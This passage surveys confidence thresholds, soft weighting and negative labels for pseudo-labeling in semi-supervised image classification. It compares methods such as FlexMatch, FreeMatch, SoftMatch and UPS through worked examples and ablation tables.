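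On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, alignment reduced FixMatch's error from 49.95% to 40.14%. FlexMatch reached 39.94% with the same number of labels, but in a different codebase where plain FixMatch had an error of 46.42%. Alignment improved more on its own baseline, but this doesn't establish which method is better, because the two sets of runs also used different augmentations and different rules for choosing a checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, alignment lowered the error only from 11.38% to 9.47%, a drop smaller than the variation between draws of the labels.

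The weak result for the uniformity loss comes from CIFAR-10 and the strong result for alignment from CIFAR-100, so balance may still explain much of FlexMatch's gain when there are many classes. Testing that would require running all three methods on CIFAR-100 in the same codebase.

Alignment depends on a good estimate of the class frequencies. The 40-label version of SVHN has four labels for each digit, so an estimate from the labeled data would make all digits equally common, which they are not. Alignment would then favor the rarer digits too much, as FlexMatch does. ReMixMatch's results do not show how much this matters, because the method includes several other techniques besides alignment and its reported error varies. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, the error was 5.16% in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' runs, worse than FixMatch, but 2.65% in Sohn and colleagues' runs.

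### Using counts in practice

FlexMatch is a reasonable choice when the unlabeled classes are known to be about equal in size and a fixed threshold leaves some of them with few labels. A floor of 0.5 is worth adding when there are more than two classes. Each class's threshold is also worth recording during training. A threshold below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, accepts every prediction of that class, and if it stays there late in training, the class is either very hard or rare.

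Labeling a small random sample of the unlabeled images by hand can help show whether a class has few confident predictions because it is rare or because the model has learned it poorly. If 5 of 100 sampled images belong to a class that was expected to make up a third of the data, the class is rare, and its low count is weak evidence of how well the model has learned it. A fixed threshold is then the safer starting point, particularly if the model is already confident and accurate on most classes.

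## Setting thresholds from the model's average confidence

FlexMatch scales its class-wise thresholds down from a fixed τ, which someone still has to choose. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Wang and colleagues measured a FlexMatch error of 4.97% at τ = 0.95, 6.08% at 0.75 and 18.84% at 0.25. Motivated by their two-class theorem, they designed FreeMatch, which replaces τ with the model's average confidence on unlabeled data and reached an error of 4.90%.

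### The algorithm

Let q be the model's output on the light copy of an unlabeled image, C the number of classes and λ the decay of a moving average. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Average the confidence, max(q), over the batch and update the global threshold: τ ← λτ + (1 − λ) · (average confidence). It starts at 1/C.
2. Average the probability of each class over the same batch and update a running class average, p̃(c), in the same way. It also starts at 1/C.
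3. Scale the global threshold for each class: T(c) = τ · p̃(c) / max p̃.
4. Train on an image if its confidence is above the threshold for its predicted class.

Suppose the global threshold is 0.80, the average confidence in the next batch is 0.90 and λ is 0.999. The new threshold is 0.999 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.8001. One batch hardly changes it, but 1,000 such batches would raise it to 0.86, and training lasts about a million steps. The exact value of the decay λ makes little difference, as the error stayed between 4.90% and 5.03% for values from 0.9 to 0.9999.

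For the class-wise step, suppose the global threshold is 0.80 and the three class averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each average by the largest gives 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and multiplying these by the global threshold gives class thresholds of 0.80, 0.48 and 0.32. The last threshold filters out nothing, because the highest of three class probabilities is always at least one-third.

If the three classes are equally common, an average of 0.5 means the model predicts the first class too often. FreeMatch therefore sets the highest thresholds for the classes the model overpredicts, which has a similar effect to distribution alignment, although no class's threshold can exceed the global one. The averages include every image, whereas FlexMatch counts only predictions above τ. The averages also start out equal, so FreeMatch needs no separate warm-up for its class scaling. FreeMatch is also faster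 than FlexMatch, which keeps a record for every image. On ImageNet, a training step took 0.4 seconds with FreeMatch or FixMatch and 0.6 with FlexMatch.

Some images in a batch always have at least average confidence, so a threshold near the average can't exclude nearly everything, as a threshold of 0.95 can early in training. The table shows how much steadier utilization is with a threshold near the average in the earlier two-class model, which has means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1. It uses the same three classifiers as before, which differ only in confidence.

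| Steepness β | Average confidence, used as threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted at a fixed 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (underconfident) | 0.74 | 51% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 (calibrated) | 0.84 | 60% | 5.6% | 32.5% |
| 4 (overconfident) | 0.92 | 71% | 7.7% | 64.5% |

### The fairness loss

Class averages are a poor guide when the model hardly ever predicts some class. That class's threshold falls close to zero, but there are no predictions of it to accept. This can easily happen with one label per class, when a single untypical photograph may be all the model has to learn frogs from. Wang and colleagues therefore add a fairness loss, which is meant to keep the model predicting every class:

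L = −H(norm(p̃/h̃), norm(p̄/h̄))

Here H is the cross-entropy, and norm rescales a list of numbers to sum to 1. The first distribution comes from dividing the running class averages, p̃, by h̃, the running share of pseudo-labels in each class. The second comes from only the accepted images in the current batch, by dividing the model's average output on their heavy copies, p̄, by h̄, the share of those copies that the model assigns to each class. The loss has a weight of 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the data set and the number of labeled images.

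Dividing by these shares keeps the loss from penalizing a batch for its random mix of classes. Suppose 80% of the accepted images in a batch are cats, and the average output is 0.79 for cat and 0.21 for dog. The ratios are 0.99 and 1.05, which become a nearly even 0.48 and 0.52 when rescaled to sum to 1.

Anyone reimplementing this loss should check its sign against the released code. Wang and colleagues write that the loss pulls the batch's distribution toward the model's running distribution, but they print it as a negative cross-entropy, and minimizing that pushes the two distributions apart. Liu and colleagues, who reuse the loss in *MTSSL*, print it without the minus sign.

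Wang and colleagues compared several ways of balancing the predictions on CIFAR-10 with one label per class:

| Balancing method | Error (%) | Spread over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.37 | 7.70 |
| Uniform target | 9.57 | 6.67 |
| Uniform target, batch divided by class shares | 12.07 | 5.23 |
| Distribution alignment as in ReMixMatch | 11.06 | 8.21 |
| Distribution alignment as in AdaMatch | 32.94 | 1.83 |
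| FreeMatch's fairness loss | 8.07 | 4.24 |

The fairness loss lowered the average error by 2.3 points, but the spreads are too large to establish a gain of that size from three runs. Some of the spread probably comes from the labeled images, since the three sets ranged from highly typical to atypical examples. Comparing results on each set separately would be more informative than comparing averages. Adding the loss to FlexMatch reduced its error from 13.85% to 12.60%, again with spreads of eight points or more.

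The only clear result is that AdaMatch's alignment failed. The alignment's target is the model's predictions on the labeled batch, and Wang and colleagues suggest that ten labeled images are too few to represent the true class frequencies. With 40 labels, adding the fairness loss reduced FreeMatch's error only from 4.92% to 4.90%.

### Which part of the threshold matters

Wang and colleagues also compared threshold rules on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, leaving out the fairness loss:

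| Threshold rule | Error (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.95 (FixMatch) | 7.47 | 0.28 |
| FreeMatch's global threshold only | 6.06 | 0.65 |
| AdaMatch's relative threshold | 6.09 | 0.65 |
| Fixed 0.95 with FreeMatch's class scaling | 5.13 | 0.03 |
| Fixed 0.95 with FlexMatch's class scaling | 4.97 | 0.06 |
| FreeMatch's global threshold and class scaling | 4.92 | 0.04 |
| FreeMatch's global threshold with FlexMatch's class scaling | 8.40 | 2.49 |
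| CBST | 16.65 | 2.90 |

Most of the gain comes from class scaling, which alone reduced the error by 2.34 points, compared with 2.55 for the full method. The adaptive global threshold reduced it by 1.41 points alone, but by only 0.21 when added to class scaling. FlexMatch, which uses a fixed τ, came within 0.05 points of the full method. On this data, the main benefit of the adaptive global threshold is therefore avoiding the trial and error of finding a good τ.

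Wang and colleagues argue that average confidence on unlabeled data reflects the whole data set better than AdaMatch's average over a labeled batch. The two global rules had almost the same error in this test, so the result doesn't support that claim.

The poor result from combining FreeMatch's global threshold with FlexMatch's scaling may come from lowering the thresholds twice. If the global threshold is 0.60 and a class has half the leading class's count, FlexMatch's convex map lowers its threshold to 0.20. FreeMatch's linear scaling would give 0.30 for a class with half the leading class's average. Wang and colleagues interpret the large spread as instability in FlexMatch's scaling. They attribute CBST's high error to its preset share of accepted labels, which doesn't adjust to the model's progress. CBST was designed for segmentation in separate rounds, so this result may not carry over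 to its original use.

Liu and colleagues provide similar evidence on STL-10 with 40 labels. When they replaced FixMatch's fixed threshold of 0.95 with a global threshold learned by gradient descent, accuracy rose from 64.03% to 66.47%. Adding FreeMatch's class scaling and fairness loss to the learned threshold raised accuracy to 85.41%, compared with 84.46% for FreeMatch itself. Those two additions therefore account for about 19 of the 21 points gained over FixMatch, although the experiment can't separate their effects.

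Learning the threshold also introduces new settings. Raising the threshold removes examples from the unlabeled loss, so plain gradient descent pushes it above 1, where no example passes. Liu and colleagues prevent this by keeping the threshold between 0 and 1 and adding a penalty for values close to 1, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight. The starting value also matters. With a starting threshold of 0.3, the model made more early mistakes than with 0.6, and they grew worse as training continued.

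### House numbers and rare classes

FreeMatch still needed manual settings on SVHN. Wang and colleagues found that a low threshold early in training prevented the model from separating the digits into clusters. They therefore trained it on the labeled images alone for 2,048 steps, then kept the thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95. Within that range, FreeMatch is almost the same as FixMatch, and with 1,000 labels both had an error of 1.96%.

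The method therefore still involves thresholds chosen by hand. Someone with a new data set can't know in advance whether it will behave like CIFAR-10 or like SVHN. If the model is accurate early on and the classes differ in size, a run with a floor of 0.90 is a sensible comparison.

Unequal class sizes cause the same problem as in FlexMatch. In the earlier example with 800 cats, 100 dogs and 100 rabbits, a model that labels nearly everything correctly has class averages of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With a global threshold of 0.95, the thresholds for dogs and rabbits are about 0.12, which filters out nothing.

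Results conflict on whether FreeMatch outperforms FixMatch on long-tailed data. On CIFAR-10 with the largest class 50 times the size of the smallest, Wang and colleagues report an error of 17.7% for FreeMatch and 18.5% for FixMatch. At a ratio of 150, the errors were 28.8% and 31.2%. When they added ABC, a method designed for imbalanced data, the two were nearly equal at both ratios. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* reports that, at a ratio of 50, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) was 71.9% for FreeMatch and 79.2% for FixMatch. The paper marks its FreeMatch result, but not its FixMatch result, as coming from a new implementation, so differences in code may explain part of the gap.

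One remedy is to average confidence separately within each predicted class. *Dual Cross-image Semantic Consistency with Self-aware Pseudo Labeling* (Wu, Wang and Cui, 2025) does this for medical scans, where a teacher (a moving average of the student, the model being trained) supplies the pseudo-labels. Each class's threshold starts at 1/C, as in FreeMatch. It then follows the student's average probability for that class, but only over the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the teacher assigns to the class. This rule would give dogs and rabbits in the animal photographs high thresholds once the model was confident about them, however rare they were.

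### Dependence on calibration

In a calibrated model, average confidence equals accuracy, so FreeMatch's global threshold would track how often the model is right. Training on pseudo-labels tends to make confidence and accuracy diverge. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the loss. After some training, the lightly and heavily augmented copies of an image get the same top class for more than 80% of the accepted images. For those images, the loss is the negative logarithm of the model's own confidence. This loss pushes the model strongly toward certainty even when it is undecided. If a two-class output is exactly even, a loss on ordinary entropy has no gradient, but this loss still pushes the output toward the class the pseudo-label names.

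Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision models and measured the effect with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, the calibration error was 27.8 points for FixMatch, 22.0 for FlexMatch and 18.3 for FreeMatch. On STL-10 with 40 labels, it was close to 10 points for all three. FreeMatch's classification error on STL-10 was 14.9%, so if the miscalibration was all overconfidence, its average confidence would have been about 95% and its accuracy about 85%.

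Overconfidence causes fewer problems for a relative threshold than for a fixed one, because the relative threshold rises with the model's confidence. In the two-class calculation, the share of pseudo-labels accepted varied far less under the average-confidence rule than under the fixed one. But the relative rule still accepted more wrong labels as confidence grew. It also can't filter out mistakes that the model is unusually confident about.

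Reducing overconfidence can improve accuracy. Mishra and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the raw score of the top class exceeds another class's score by more than a set margin. For FreeMatch on STL-10 with 40 labels, the penalty cut the calibration error from 10.49 to 3.74 points and the classification error from 14.88% to 13.18%. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it barely changed the classification error (16.18% to 16.09%). Across three methods and six settings, the classification error fell in 16 of 18 cases, though often by less than the spread between runs.

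An earlier paper, *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022), varied the settings of FixMatch and another method and found that better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. Each setting affects more than calibration, so this pattern alone doesn't show that calibration caused the improvement. The paper therefore then studied techniques that mainly adjust calibration. *CalibrateMix* (2025) still describes semi-supervised models as often overconfident in their pseudo-labels, and notes that neither FixMatch nor FlexMatch corrects for this directly.

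Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FreeMatch's adjustments still rest on the model's own predictions. *ReCalMatch* (2026) raises this reliance as an objection to fixed, class-wise and self-adjusting thresholds. For telling very similar categories apart, it adds a reliability signal from outside the classifier, based on semantic prototypes, which are reference representations of the classes.

### Letting labeled data guide the threshold

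Labeled examples provide another check, because they show which of the model's confident predictions are right. *ThreshGuide* uses them to set class-wise thresholds for outlining abdominal organs. At each step, a teacher that averages the student's recent weights labels the voxels of some labeled scans. For each class, the algorithm ranks the N voxels that the teacher assigned to it by confidence and scores every possible cutoff:

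F = (1 + b²) · r / (b²N + k)

Here k is the number of voxels above the cutoff, r is how many of those are classified correctly, and b sets the balance between accuracy and coverage. Each class's threshold then moves toward the confidence at its best cutoff through a moving average.

Suppose the teacher labels ten voxels as pancreas. Ranked from most to least confident, the first six are right, the seventh is wrong, the eighth is right and the last two are wrong. With b = 0.5, accepting the top six scores 0.88 and accepting the top eight scores 0.83, so the threshold target is the confidence of the sixth voxel. With b = 1, the top six score 0.75 and the top eight score 0.78, so the target drops to the confidence of the eighth voxel. ThreshGuide uses a smaller b for classes with few predicted voxels or many errors, which makes their thresholds stricter. By contrast, FreeMatch would lower the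 threshold for a class with few predictions.

The ablation used 80 labeled and 1,200 unlabeled scans and measured overlap with the true organs by the Dice score, where 100 is perfect:

| Threshold rule | Dice |
|---|---|
| Fixed 0.95 | 82.63 |
| One threshold guided by labeled scans | 83.40 |
| A separate guided threshold for each class | 83.53 |
| With b adjusted for class size | 83.69 |
| With b also adjusted for errors | 83.62 |
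| With a moving average as well | 84.01 |

Unlike in FreeMatch's results on CIFAR-10, the global step brought the largest gain, 0.77 points, and separate thresholds for each class added only 0.13. The two experiments differ in task, data and how they set thresholds, so a benefit from class-wise thresholds on one kind of data is weak evidence that they will help on another.

ThreshGuide scored 0.6 to 2.1 points higher than FreeMatch in four settings across two collections of scans. With 80 labeled scans, it led by 1.35 points on average and by more than four points on each of the small adrenal glands. The extra calculations added less than 2% to the training time.

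This approach relies on labeled and unlabeled scans being alike, which is more plausible for scans than for varied photographs because human anatomy is similar from person to person. It also needs many labeled predictions, including some wrong ones. A scan supplies many voxels, but a classifier may soon memorize 40 labeled photographs, a problem that also affects AdaMatch's threshold. The best cutoff then accepts every labeled prediction and doesn't indicate how often the model is wrong on new images. Keeping some labels out of training would avoid the problem, but with only 40, there are few to spare.

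## Weighting pseudo-labels instead of cutting them off

FreeMatch's global threshold is a running average of the model's confidence. If that average is 0.80, then before any scaling by class, an image with confidence 0.81 counts in full and one with 0.79 is ignored, although the two labels are about equally likely to be right. SoftMatch uses the same running average but gradually reduces an image's weight as its confidence drops further below it.

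### The Gaussian weight

SoftMatch tracks the mean μ and the variance σ² of the model's confidence on unlabeled images, both as moving averages. An image at or above the mean has a weight of 1 in the loss. Below the mean, the weight follows one side of a bell curve:

λ = exp(−(confidence − μ)² / 2σ²)

Suppose the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10. An image with confidence 0.70 lies one standard deviation below the mean, so its weight is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues divide the variance by four, which halves the standard deviation to 0.05. The same image then lies two standard deviations below the mean, and its weight drops to exp(−2), or 0.14.

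| Confidence | Weight with the full variance | Weight with a quarter of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

With a quarter of the variance, the weight is one half at a confidence of 0.74 and nearly zero at 0.60, so the rule works much like a threshold with a gradual cutoff.

The running mean starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and the running variance starts at 1. No image can have a confidence below 1/C, so every image has full weight at the start of training. Each batch contributes only a thousandth of the updated values, so this lenient phase lasts a few thousand steps out of about a million. Later the mean rises and the variance falls. At a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.05, an image with confidence 0.95 has a weight of 0.49, whereas FixMatch would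 give it full weight.

SoftMatch helped most when labels were scarce. With 40 labels on SVHN, its error was 2.33%, compared with 3.81% for FixMatch and 8.19% for FlexMatch. With 40 labels on STL-10, its error was 21.42%, compared with 29.15% for FlexMatch, though both results varied by more than three points between runs. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, the errors of SoftMatch (2.01%) and FixMatch (1.96%) were nearly equal. *HADUA* (2026), which recognizes the emotions of people who are not in the labeled data, uses the same Gaussian weight instead of a fixed 0.95 threshold.

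### Uniform alignment

SoftMatch also corrects for classes that the model predicts too often or too rarely. It rescales predictions as distribution alignment does, with equal class frequencies as the target.

Uniform alignment uses the rescaled prediction only to calculate the weight and takes the label from the original prediction. In the earlier example with average predictions of 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for dog, distribution alignment turned a narrow cat prediction into a dog label. Uniform alignment would keep the cat label, but the rescaling would change how confident the original prediction must be to get full weight. At a mean confidence of 0.80, a dog label needs an original confidence of only 0.63, while a cat label needs 0.90.

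The printed formula calculates the weight from the largest rescaled probability, even if that belongs to a class other than the label. If the average predictions are 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog, a prediction of 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog is rescaled to 0.14 and 0.86. The label is still cat, but the weight comes from the 0.86 for dog, so the photograph counts in full as a cat. Using the rescaled probability of the labeled class would avoid this.

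Removing uniform alignment made SoftMatch slightly worse. On long-tailed data, aligning to a uniform target worked clearly better than aligning to the true class frequencies. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the uniform target balancing common and rare classes.

### Which parts of the rule matter

Chen and colleagues compared six weight functions: linear, quadratic, and fixed and estimated versions of a Laplacian and a Gaussian. The linear weight equals the confidence, and the quadratic weight is 1 − (1 − confidence)². A Laplacian weight falls exponentially with distance from its peak. The fixed Laplacian and Gaussian weights peak at a confidence of 1. The estimated versions use the model's running statistics to set their peak and width, and they give full weight to every pseudo-label with confidence above the peak.

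| Weight function | Weight at confidence 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 40 labels: error (%) | CIFAR-10, 250 labels: error (%) | SVHN, 40 labels: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 11.38 ± 3.92 | 5.41 ± 0.19 | 15.27 ± 28.92 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 12.44 ± 5.67 | 5.94 ± 0.22 | 84.11 ± 1.84 |
| Fixed Laplacian | 0.19 | 13.29 ± 3.33 | 5.24 ± 0.16 | 12.77 ± 10.33 |
| Fixed Gaussian | 0.25 | 7.73 ± 1.44 | 4.98 ± 0.02 | 12.95 ± 8.79 |
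| Estimated Laplacian | Varies | 5.30 ± 0.09 | 5.14 ± 0.20 | 3.12 ± 0.30 |
| Estimated Gaussian | Varies | 4.91 ± 0.12 | 4.82 ± 0.09 | 2.33 ± 0.25 |

(The spread for the linear weight on SVHN is too large for three runs that average 15.27%, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.)

With 40 labels, estimating the parameters instead of fixing them mattered more than choosing between a Laplacian and a Gaussian. The quadratic weight probably failed on SVHN because it gives doubtful labels so much weight. But this can't explain every poor result, because the fixed Laplacian gives these labels less weight than the fixed Gaussian does and still did worse on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels.

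A Gaussian with a fixed mean of 0.95 and variance of 0.01 also did worse than one whose mean and variance were estimated. On CIFAR-10, estimating a separate Gaussian for each class worked about as well as estimating a single one when there were 250 labels, but much worse when there were 40. Separate Gaussians also did badly on SVHN. Chen and colleagues explain that a good estimate requires many predictions of each class.

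The width of the curve hardly affected the error on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, which was 4.97% with the full variance, 4.82% with a quarter of it and 4.84% with a ninth. In the example above, the image with confidence 0.70 would get weights of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01 under these settings. As the variance shrinks, the rule approaches a hard cutoff at the running mean. FreeMatch, which uses such a cutoff and scales it by class, reached 4.90% with 40 labels, compared with SoftMatch's 4.91%. On CIFAR-10, using the running mean and balancing the classes seem to matter more than the gradual slope.

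### Does weighting overcome the trade-off?

Chen and colleagues say that SoftMatch overcomes the trade-off between the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels. They base this partly on the two-crescent experiment, in which FixMatch excluded about 71% of the correct labels. However, the experiment used toy data, and FixMatch can still use an excluded label later if the model's confidence rises.

On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, SoftMatch had the highest quantity and quality of pseudo-labels throughout training. But a separate model was trained with each rule, and a better model produces more confident and more accurate labels. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of SoftMatch's advantage comes directly from its weights.

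For a single model at a given moment, soft weights can't beat a well-placed threshold on quantity and quality if more confident labels are more often right. In the earlier example of four photographs, weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gave a quality of 0.96 because the last label was wrong. Moving the last photograph's 0.1 to the third leaves the quantity unchanged and raises the quality to 1. Shifting weight toward more confident labels keeps improving quality until the most confident images have full weight and the rest have none, which is how a threshold assigns weight.

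In the earlier two-class model with calibrated confidence, SoftMatch's weights without alignment give a quantity of 73%, with 8.4% of the weight on wrong labels. A threshold of about 0.75 does slightly better, accepting the same 73% with 8.2% wrong. SoftMatch's advantage is that it doesn't need a hand-tuned threshold.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the quantity never falls below half its maximum, but their proof assumes that half the images have above-average confidence, which need not be true. For example, with ten classes, 900 of 1,000 images could have a confidence of 0.20 while the other 100 have 0.90. The mean is then 0.27, and only a tenth of the images lie above it. The bound still holds in this case because the 100 confident images also widen the bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.21, so each of the other 900 images gets a weight of 0.80, and the quantity is 0.82. If the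 running mean and variance match the current predictions, no set of confidences can bring the quantity below about 0.55.

A high quantity is a drawback in this example. If the model is calibrated, 80% of the labels with confidence 0.20 are wrong, and more than 70% of the total weight falls on wrong labels. A threshold of 0.5 would accept only 100 images, but 90 of them would have the right label.

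Uniform alignment can break the guarantee, because the algorithm compares rescaled confidences with the mean of the original ones. Suppose the model labels 800 of 1,000 photographs as cats and 200 as dogs, all with confidence close to 0.80. Rescaling lowers the confidence of the cat labels to about 0.65 and raises that of the dog labels to about 0.90. The cat labels then get almost no weight, and the quantity falls to about 0.20.

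Weighting by confidence also does nothing about confident mistakes. When the mean confidence is 0.80, SoftMatch gives full weight to a wrong label with confidence 0.90, which FixMatch would leave out. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) raises this objection to both thresholds and weights, and says the risk is greatest early in training.

The pseudo-labels that thresholds reject may also be less useful than the 71% figure suggests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined the images that FixMatch rejected halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. A typical rejected image was about as close to the center of another class as to the center of its own. They then trained a small network to select useful rejected images and correct their pseudo-labels. With 100 labels, adding this network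 to FreeMatch reduced the error from 38.08% to 34.94%. When they put the selected images back into training with their original pseudo-labels, the error was 38.27%, slightly worse than without them. For RegMixMatch, a later method, using the original pseudo-labels raised the error from 39.55% to 44.51%.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that many rejected labels need correcting before they are useful, but they don't directly test SoftMatch. Jiang and colleagues average the loss over only the returned images, so each one counts at least as much as an accepted image. SoftMatch would give many of the returned images a very small weight.

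### Selectors that use more than current confidence

A second source of information can improve both the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels, because it can separate right labels from wrong ones that have the same confidence. *MarginMatch* uses the model's past predictions for this. At each step, it calculates the pseudo-margin, which is the raw score of the pseudo-labeled class minus the highest score of any other class, and updates a moving average for each image and class. If the model has kept switching between bird and plane, the average is low even when its current confidence in "plane" is high. *MarginMatch* trains on an image only if its confidence passes FlexMatch's class-wise threshold and its average margin passes a separate cutoff.

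To set the margin cutoff, MarginMatch assigns 5% of the unlabeled images to an extra class that no image belongs to. These labels are all wrong, so their margins show how the margin behaves when the model trains on a wrong label. The cutoff is the value that 95% of these margins fall below.

On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, MarginMatch reduced FlexMatch's error from 39.99% to 36.97%. It accepted only slightly fewer pseudo-labels than FlexMatch, and a smaller share of them were wrong than with FixMatch. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, where FlexMatch does poorly, MarginMatch reduced the error from 6.72% to 1.93%. Averaging past confidence instead of margins gave an error of 38.67% on CIFAR-100, so part of the gain there comes simply from using past predictions.

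Recent margins matter most: on SVHN with 40 labels, the error was 3.75% with the moving average and 18.45% with a plain average over all of training. The paper's printed update formula weights old and new margins almost equally, which doesn't match its description of how old margins fade. An ordinary moving average with a decay of 0.997 does match, so it is the better choice for reimplementing the method.

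*SemiReward* (Li, Jin et al., 2023) trains a small network to score each pseudo-label from the image and the label together. The score predicts how similar the pseudo-label is to the true label. The network learns this first from labeled images paired with artificial labels and, after 10% of training, also from accepted pseudo-labels. The method still uses a cutoff, accepting only pseudo-labels with above-average scores. On STL-10 with 40 labels and a pretrained network, it reduced the error of a SoftMatch or FreeMatch baseline from 17.51% to 9.72%, but on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels it reduced the error only from 15.97% to 15.62%. It also works for predicting numbers, such as a person's age, where there is no class confidence to threshold. The later stage of training treats accepted pseudo-labels as true, so mistakes in them can affect the scores too. Li and colleagues also say that reliable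 selection requires several passes through the labeler and the scoring network.

Other methods also estimate uncertainty from the probabilities of the remaining classes. If the confidence in "cat" is 0.60, the other 0.40 may all belong to "dog" or be spread thinly over many classes. *CoVar* treats the first case as less reliable and computes a Gaussian weight from both the confidence and this spread. Adding it to SimPLE, an existing method, reduced the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels from 5.89% to 4.81%. But when a wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.99, the spread provides little information because only 0.01 is left for the other classes.

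*Semi-Supervised Dual-Threshold Contrastive Learning for Ultrasound Image Classification and Segmentation* (Zhang, Lai and Kong, 2025) adds an entropy cutoff to the confidence cutoff. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The method calculates both entropy and confidence from the same prediction. With only two classes, such as benign and malignant, confidence determines entropy exactly, so the entropy cutoff can only make the confidence cutoff stricter. *Uncertainty-aware Long-tailed Weights Model the Utility of Pseudo-labels for Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) instead gives the model several prediction heads and weights images by uncertainty, in addition to using a confidence threshold.

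### When to weight and when to cut

Weighting suits a model whose confidence is well spread and ranks its labels reliably, especially when no one knows a good threshold. With enough held-out labels, you can check this by grouping images by confidence and measuring each group's accuracy. If accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 70%, the less confident groups still contain useful labels and can be kept at lower weights. If it falls to near chance below some confidence, a cutoff there is safer. SoftMatch's lenient early weighting is also risky if the first pseudo-labels are mostly wrong.

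Some methods combine weighting with cutoffs. *DiCaP* (2025), a method for images that can have several labels at once, weights pseudo-labels by their estimated chance of being correct. Very ambiguous predictions still caused trouble, so it adds two cutoffs for each class to separate them from the confident ones. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (Kong and Kim, 2025) uses labeled scans to train one network that scores pseudo-labels and another that sets the threshold by object class and distance. It then weights the accepted labels by confidence.

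If the model's confidence is close to 1 on every example, it is of little use for weighting or cutting off pseudo-labels, and prediction history is a better candidate. Otherwise, SoftMatch is worth comparing with a hard cutoff at the same running mean, with uniform alignment in both. If the error rates are about equal, the gradual weights don't help on that data.

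## Learning from low-confidence predictions by ruling classes out

Soft weights keep a doubtful pseudo-label but reduce its influence. Negative labels instead train the model to give low probability to classes that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives a blurry photograph a probability of 0.42 for cat, 0.34 for dog, 0.10 for deer and 0.02 for each of the other seven, including truck. A threshold of 0.95 rejects the photograph, and "cat" may well be wrong, but the picture is very unlikely to show a truck.

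### Negative labels

A negative label, or complementary label, names a class that an example does not belong to. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) traces the idea to work by Ishida and others in 2017, who wanted to make data collection cheaper. If p(c) is the model's probability for an excluded class c, the loss is

−log(1 − p(c))

It is zero when p(c) is 0 and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1.

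One negative label provides little information. If ten classes are equally likely at first, a positive label narrows them to one and provides log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. Ruling out "truck" leaves nine and provides log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, about 1/22 as much. Ruling out all seven unlikely classes leaves three and provides 1.74 bits.

Ruling out a class also gives a weak training signal. The loss for "not a truck" is −log(0.98), or 0.02, compared with 0.87 for the positive label "cat". The gradient on the excluded class's raw score equals p(c), the model's probability for that class, so the safest exclusions change the model least. The model can learn more from a heavily distorted copy of the image, where its probability for truck may be 0.15.

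*NLNL* (2019) uses negative labels to train on data in which some of the given labels are wrong. It draws the excluded class at random from all classes except the given one. If there are ten classes and 30% of the given labels are wrong, only about 3.3% of the negative labels are wrong, because the draw excludes the true class one time in nine when the given label is wrong. According to *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* (2021), if the true class is excluded when the model already favors it, the loss is large and raises the probabilities of all the other classes, so the model underfits that example. *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* (2023) reduces this risk by excluding only the less likely classes.

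### UPS

Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, use both confidence and uncertainty to select positive and negative labels. Their method is called uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection (UPS). Like Curriculum Labeling, it works in rounds and trains a new network from scratch in each. It measures uncertainty by running each image through the network ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, and taking the standard deviation of each class's probability. Both tests in a row must be met:

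| Label | Probability of the class | Standard deviation over ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | At least 0.7 | At most 0.05 |
| Negative | At most 0.05 | At most 0.005 |

If half the passes give "ship" a probability of 0.01 and half give 0.05, the average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.02, which is too high for UPS to rule out "ship". An image with a positive label gets the usual cross-entropy loss. For other images, UPS averages −log(1 − p(c)) over the excluded classes.

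Rizve and colleagues tested each part on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Error with 1,000 labels (%) | Error with 4,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 27.66 | 16.65 |
| All pseudo-labels, no selection | 22.60 | 12.94 |
| Confidence thresholds only | 16.50 | 10.02 |
| Confidence thresholds only, with better calibration from dropout | 13.68 | 8.09 |
| Full method without negative labels | 9.46 | 6.64 |
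| Full method | 8.14 | 6.36 |

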